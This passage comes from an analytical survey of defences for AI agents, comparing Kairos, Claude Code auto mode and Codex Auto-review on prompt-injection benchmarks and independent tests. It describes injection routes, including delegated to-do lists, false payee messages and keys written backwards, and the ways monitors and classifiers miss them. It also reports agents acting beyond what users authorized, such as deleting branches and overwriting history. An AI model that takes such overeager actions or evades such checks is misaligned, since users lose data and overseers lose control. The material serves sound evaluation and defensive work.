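The first half of that conclusion overstates what the rules did. The operator's file in these tests contained no forbidding rules, because the team did not want its own knowledge of the attacks to influence the results. The rules only picked out suspicious effects, and in the full version of Kairos every refusal came from the model. The strict version shows that the rules are good at picking out attacks, but stopping those attacks in the full version also depended on GPT-4.1, which was good at refusing the ones it received.

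Smaller deciding models also refused attacks well. Hempel and colleagues tested all nine pairings of three Qwen3.5 sizes as agent and deciding model on the banking tasks, and attacks succeeded at most 2.1 percent of the time in each pairing. With two of the three agents, benign utility was about 12 points lower with the smallest deciding model than with the next size up, a difference of only two of the 16 banking tasks.

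### Open-ended tasks and an adaptive attacker

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan. AgentDyn's own 60 tasks all require replanning. Each also includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as one on a checkout page to log in first, so a defence that makes the agent ignore every instruction it finds will fail them.

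Most benchmarks use fixed injected text, so a defence may learn to recognise its wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for this weakness by having a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, based only on whether earlier versions succeeded or failed.

The agent was GPT-4o on AgentDyn and GPT-4o-mini on AutoDojo. Hempel and colleagues ran Kairos themselves but took the figures for Progent and the undefended agent from the two benchmarks' papers. They left CaMeL out of the AgentDyn comparison, so its row comes directly from Li and colleagues.

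| Test | Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 33.2 |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% | 6.6 |
| AgentDyn | CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| AgentDyn | Kairos | 1.7% | 51.7% | 50.8 |
| AutoDojo | None | 52.4% | 66.7% | 31.7 |
| AutoDojo | Progent | 7.7% | 63.2% | 58.3 |
| AutoDojo | Kairos | 8.8% | 65.3% | 59.6 |

A model that decides late has its clearest advantage on the open-ended tasks. CaMeL completed none of them because it fixes its program before the task begins. Progent can change its policy during the task, but Li and colleagues found that it assigned permissions less accurately when there were many tools. They also found that its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. Kairos completed one task fewer than the undefended agent.

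When attacks were present on AgentDyn, Kairos completed 37.1 percent of tasks, compared with 55.5 percent for the undefended agent. Later steps often needed the real result of an effect that the monitor was holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 percent of their completion rate, and tasks that continued past two or more kept 62 percent. Releasing an effect does not make its values trusted, so the monitor also defers the next effect that uses the same value.

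Kairos and Progent performed about equally well against the adaptive attacker. The attacks that still worked on Kairos mostly exploited requests that delegate authority to a document. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. If an attacker can add an item to the list, the deciding model may treat it as authorised by the user. The electricity bill falls into a middle group in their classification, where the user names the action but leaves details such as the payee to a document.

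### Conditions the tests did not cover

AgentDojo simulates its tools inside a single program, so the agent had no virtual machine boundary to cross. Hempel and colleagues instead converted each tool call into an event for the monitor to evaluate. They tested the real boundary only for speed, and it added about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to a network request.

The simulation also gave the monitor more information than it would have in use. The monitor received the name and arguments of each tool, and the operator's file identified which argument held the destination. At a real boundary it would receive only file operations and requests, so it could apply fewer rules and would have to leave more decisions to the model.

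None of the three benchmarks contains an attack like the script in the software project, in which each step looks legitimate. The strict version also switched off holding and the deciding model together. The experiments therefore do not measure how much the model gains from waiting, the main idea of the design.

Each configuration ran once, and the agent models were old. In AgentDyn, Li and colleagues focused on older models because the developers of newer ones had probably trained them on the standard attack text. Ma and colleagues found that this text succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 percent of cases. Even a monitor that did nothing would appear to work with such a model, so the adaptive test is more informative for current agents.

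Matching values also works only if the agent does not disguise them. An attacker could inject an instruction to write a secret key backwards, and the monitor would no longer recognise the key. The attacker would still need a destination that the rules allow, such as a public forum where the agent normally posts. Hempel and colleagues do not require authorization to withstand deliberate disguise and rely on confinement alone against it.

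Matching can also fail without any disguise. The monitor checks whether a value came from a trusted source but not what it was for. It would therefore approve paying the electricity money to the landlord, another saved payee, without consulting the model.

Finally, the deciding model has to read text that an attacker may have written, since that text is the evidence. Ma and colleagues found that adaptive attacks generally work better on defences in which a learned component runs during the task. Their attacker knew nothing about the particular defence. Hempel and colleagues, however, want to withstand an attacker who knows the rules and the deciding model, and could practise on a copy. They say their results therefore set no upper limit on how often such an attacker would succeed.

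### Which guarantee depends on the model

An operator can easily change the policy in Kairos without changing the monitor, by editing the rules file or by replacing the model that decides with a person or another model. The prototype still has some policy built in, such as the assumption that every request to fetch a page needs an immediate answer.

The enforcing part also works without interpretation. It compares strings and sensitivity levels, and holds, releases or discards effects regardless of what they mean. The deciding model handles everything that needs interpretation, and Hempel and colleagues leave it out of the trusted computing base for confinement. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes a similar boundary for classifiers that contribute to a policy decision, with deterministic enforcement covering the decision's outcome but not the classifier.

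The three confinement guarantees hold whatever the model decides. If a false message about a new bank account persuades the model to release a payment, the money will go to the thief, even though the payment waited at the boundary for the model's decision and the monitor recorded that decision and the reason given. Engineers can only measure how often the model makes that mistake, and the 2.7 and 8.8 percent figures apply only to the attacks, models and simulated tools in those tests.

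## A classifier in place of the human approver

Kairos is a research prototype, but developers already use products in which a model decides whether an agent may act. One is Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which originally asked its user before running most commands or changing files. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described it as a preview for long tasks and recommended running it only in isolated environments. In August auto mode became the default on several plans, and Anthropic now lists it as the usual starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

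### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the change by noting that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, which may mean that they read plans more closely, or just that plans more often need changing.

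Many users avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among Codex users at OpenAI. Without a classifier, these users' commands would often have run with no review.

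### The path of a decision

Auto mode is meant for cases like this one from Anthropic's internal log. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project, and it can exist on the user's machine, a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected a group by name and issued a command to delete them.

In auto mode, an action like this goes through up to five steps.

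1. Ordinary code compares the action with rules that the user or the user's organization has written. A "deny" rule blocks it and an "ask" rule brings up a prompt. Actions that only read, and actions that match a narrow "allow" rule, normally go ahead. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit any program, because otherwise the classifier would never receive the most dangerous commands.
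2. Edits to files inside the project directory go ahead without the classifier. This saves time on routine coding, and Anthropic reasons that people can review such edits later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, requests to websites and the creation of sub-agents. The classifier first gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to lean towards blocking.
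4. If that answer is to block, the classifier receives the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the user. If no user is present, the program stops.

The command to delete the branches would reach the third step. Anthropic expects the classifier to block it, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

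### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. To finish a task, an agent could write that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier, and a classifier that read this might allow the deletion. Injected instructions arrive in tool results, so removing the results prevents the classifier from following those instructions.

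Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. When it received the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions (ones that went beyond what the user had authorized). When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier often cannot tell where a value came from. If an assistant that paid electricity bills worked this way, the classifier would read the user's request and a payment call containing an account number, but not the bill or the thief's message, so it could not tell which of those two had supplied the number. The deciding model in Kairos does read the untrusted text, which could mislead it.

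Two further checks cover some of what the classifier cannot read. A separate detector scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads the results. The classifier also reviews each task the agent hands to a sub-agent, because inside the sub-agent the task takes the place of the user's message and would look fully authorized.

### Codex's reviewer

OpenAI's Auto-review has a narrower role, since Codex uses it only when the agent asks for something that its sandbox or approval settings do not already allow. However, its reviewer receives more information. According to OpenAI, this includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the action that needs approval, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, as long as it changes nothing.

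Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one denied action for a single retry. The retry still goes to the reviewer model, which can refuse it despite the user's approval if its policy does not let users overrule that kind of denial.

In OpenAI's illustrative sample, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

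Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to test how well the reviewer catches dangerous actions. It denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of the actions in three categories of prompt injection. When deletions and data tampering were included, the second figure fell to 90.2 percent, mainly because the reviewer rated the additional cases as too minor to block, and the researchers often agreed with that rating. It approved 99.1 percent of the real requests that users had approved. That last test treats the users' approvals as correct, although one of OpenAI's reasons for building Auto-review was that users approve commands without understanding them.

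OpenAI's own testers also found that the reviewer approved some commands it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues write that the design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" and do not expect such systems to provide guarantees.

### Anthropic's first measurements

Anthropic published its first error rates for auto mode soon after the launch, using the model Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier.

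| Test set | Number of actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. A bank might prefer more interruptions and fewer misses. Anthropic made that choice when it designed the two stages, so the choice is residual policy for a user who can edit only the rules.

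Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, and with only 52 cases, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes), and the agent tried to overwrite the branch's history. The request was related to the action but did not authorize it. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all prompts, but arguably worse for people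 who check every action carefully.

### Testers against the classifier

In August, Anthropic published a direct comparison with human approvers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

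The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the total from 937 to 943. Testers also tired within single sessions, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate stayed the same.

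The study is good evidence that people who click through prompts all day are bad at catching dangerous commands. It is weaker evidence about developers at work, because the testers were in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study did not test the classifier's known weakness, which is actions that look reasonable but exceed the request. Anthropic designed the study and does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused.

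Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or in how careful they were. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

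Outside testers have also helped improve the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had withheld. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

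### The Trajectory Labs injection tests

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios, did not show them to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data.

| Product and model | Permission mode | Attack success rate |
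|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Claude Code, average across its latest models | no permission checks | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | no permission checks | 19.03% |

The zeros are very little evidence about the classifier, because the Claude models already resisted almost every attack without it. The tests are more informative about Auto-review, which stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing only the auto mode and Auto-review rows is a misleading way to judge the permission systems, because the difference between those rows comes mostly from the underlying models.

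Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and that version might score differently.

### An independent stress test

The first outside evaluation produced a far worse figure than Anthropic's. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 routine server administration requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, varied how explicit each request was, how many items it could cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

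In one case the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The simulated system contains that job and several others with similar names, which the agent must leave alone. Every request came with an exact list of permitted targets, so the team could mark each action as authorized or not.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected a target outside the permitted list, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81.0 percent.

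| Actions counted | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 project edits, which skip it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

This result differs from Anthropic's 17 percent for two reasons. Ji and colleagues counted project edits, which the classifier does not review, and this accounts for the difference between 81 and 70 percent. The remaining gap comes mainly from the requests, which deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. To decide such a case, the classifier would need to know who owned which job, but that information was in the tool results that Claude Code withholds from it. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, where the boundary between permitted and forbidden targets is usually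 clearer. Ji and colleagues say that the two rates are not comparable and that theirs does not contradict Anthropic's.

The 81 percent also depends heavily on one of the four tasks. The task of removing stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the rate would have been 64 percent. A language model judged the actions, though a person who checked 50 of them agreed with it on 44. The tests used one agent model in simulated environments, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

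Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7 to 32.8 percent. Nearly all the improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier stopped the agent from touching production systems.

### Permissions that no task needed

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a newer independent test in *Ajar*. They generated thousands of tool calls that the tasks in AgentDojo do not require, and tested whether five defences would allow each one. The results therefore do not depend on what an agent happens to attempt. In one banking task, the user wants the agent to update a standing order for rent. The unneeded calls include checking the account balance, which is harmless, and redirecting another standing order to an attacker's account.

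Each unneeded call *c* has a weight *w*(*c*), from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The score is

leakage = Σ *w*(*c*) over the unneeded calls allowed ÷ Σ *w*(*c*) over all unneeded calls offered.

If a defence allowed the balance check (weight 1) and refused the redirected payment (weight 27), its leakage on those two calls would be 1/28, or about 0.04.

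Auto mode scored 0.30, while the other four defences, including Progent, CaMeL and AC4A, scored between 0.08 and 0.13. A plain list of permitted tool names, with no check on the arguments, scored 0.36. Auto mode lowered completion of ordinary tasks by only 3.4 points. But Progent, using the same model to make decisions, scored 0.10 and did not lower task completion at all, so a defence can be strict without interfering with ordinary work.

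Some of the difference arises because auto mode's rules target dangerous actions rather than actions that are merely unnecessary. The test was also awkward to apply to auto mode, because Sharma and colleagues had to instruct the agent to propose each call and could score only the calls it actually made. AgentDojo's own checks confirm 27 percent of the labels, and the rest follow from the team's rules about what a task needs. The score measures how much a defence leaves open, not how often an attack would succeed.

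### The same text under a different model

An administrator can change what auto mode permits without changing the code of Claude Code. The classifier's instructions are a fixed template with slots for the user's policy. At launch, the three slots listed the systems to trust, the actions to block and the exceptions to allow. Anthropic has since divided the blocking rules into "soft" and "hard" denials. The entries are ordinary prose. In the documentation, Anthropic advises administrators to write them as if they were describing their systems to a new engineer.

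Auto mode therefore seems to do well at letting someone replace the policy. But the template, which is the same for everyone, also contains policy, such as how the classifier should recognize consent. The default rules can also change with a new release. In March they blocked the agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. The current defaults allow it, so the policy has changed even for users who never edited it.

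Replacing the model can have a similar effect. The policy in force is the set of actions the model allows when given the written policy, so switching models can change that set even if the written policy stays the same. The default classifier was Sonnet 4.6 at launch and is now Sonnet 5, and users can choose a different one.

*Ajar* measures this effect in another system, Permission Assistant, a research design in which a model reads the user's request and a proposed call and predicts whether to permit the call. Sharma and colleagues ran it with identical instructions on two models. With Sonnet 5, leakage was 0.08 and the system allowed 96 percent of the calls that tasks needed. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, leakage rose to 0.13 and the share of needed calls allowed fell to 82 percent. Nobody could have predicted from the instructions that the smaller model would do worse on both measures.

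Even the same model sometimes applies the text differently. When Sharma and colleagues repeated auto mode's test with identical input, about one in twenty verdicts changed. Hydra's comparison of rights bits gives the same answer every time, even on a new processor.

### Deny rules and hard denials

Claude Code has two kinds of rule that sound equally absolute. One is the *deny rule*, which is part of the permission settings. Ordinary code checks each tool call against it before the classifier receives anything, and Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces such rules. If an organization puts a deny rule in its managed settings, neither the user nor the classifier can override it.

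A *hard denial* is a sentence in the classifier's instructions. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets to outside parties. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve this, even when the user asks. An exception or a specific request can override a soft denial. For example, a request to "force-push this branch" permits a force-push, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not.

A hard denial applies only if the classifier recognizes an action as a leak. If it mistakes an upload to a stranger's server for a routine backup, it will allow the upload. In Anthropic's early test, the classifier missed 5.7 percent of synthetic leaks. That test predates hard denials, so it does not measure how well they work, but it shows the kind of error that remains possible. Like a rule in an agent's own prompt, a hard denial works only if a model applies it, although here that model is not the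 one doing the task.

Deny rules have the opposite weakness. The code will certainly block any command a rule matches, but the rule matches the command's text, not its effect, and no list of command patterns can express "never send our secrets to an outsider". Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around a program. The documentation recommends a sandbox for limits that do not depend on how the agent words a command.

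An organization can also misjudge which of its rules are firm. Administrators can add soft denials that apply to everyone, but a developer's personal exception may override them. Anthropic calls this combination "not a hard policy boundary".

### Policy or mechanism?

The classifier is arguably part of policy because it replaced a person who supplied policy, as a manager does when approving payments. In auto mode, Claude Code still holds each action until a verdict arrives, and blocks it if the verdict is no or if no readable verdict comes. Enforcing the verdict this way requires no interpretation. The classifier makes mistakes, but the testers made many more, and nobody concluded from their 13.6 percent that Claude Code's enforcement was broken.

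The classifier and the code that enforces its decisions can also fail separately. *Approval Laundering* (2026) points out that even a perfect classifier does not guarantee that the approved action is the one that runs. Ordinary code has to ensure this, whether a person or a classifier makes the decision.

The opposing argument is that when an administrator writes a hard denial, that sentence is the policy and the classifier only enforces it. If the classifier misclassifies an upload, the error is in the enforcement, not the policy. The classifier is therefore part of the trusted computing base for anyone who relies on the rule. Like a rule in a prompt, it fails Anderson's requirement of complete analysis.

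Each side is looking at a different boundary. A login program, for example, is policy to the kernel but mechanism to the administrator who issues accounts. Human approvers also have both roles. A clerk ordered never to pay an unlisted account decides which payments the program makes, but is carrying out the company's decision. The second argument therefore shows that a written rule was never firmer than whoever had to apply it, but not that replacing the person turned a policy into a mechanism.

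Users who approve a command on their own machine give permission by clicking, even if they were careless, whereas a classifier can only infer from earlier messages what the user would permit. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors in this inference. For example, a careful user who reads a prompt about deleting branches knows which branches they meant. The classifier will lack that information if the user hasn't written it down, however accurate it becomes.

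Someone deciding how far to rely on such a system needs to know which limits remain after a wrong approval. In Codex, the sandbox still confines everything that the reviewer has not released from it. Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, which is independent of auto mode and can be used alongside it. Without a sandbox, a shell command that the classifier wrongly approves runs with the user's full authority, and the deny and ask rules are the only remaining limits that Claude Code enforces without a model.
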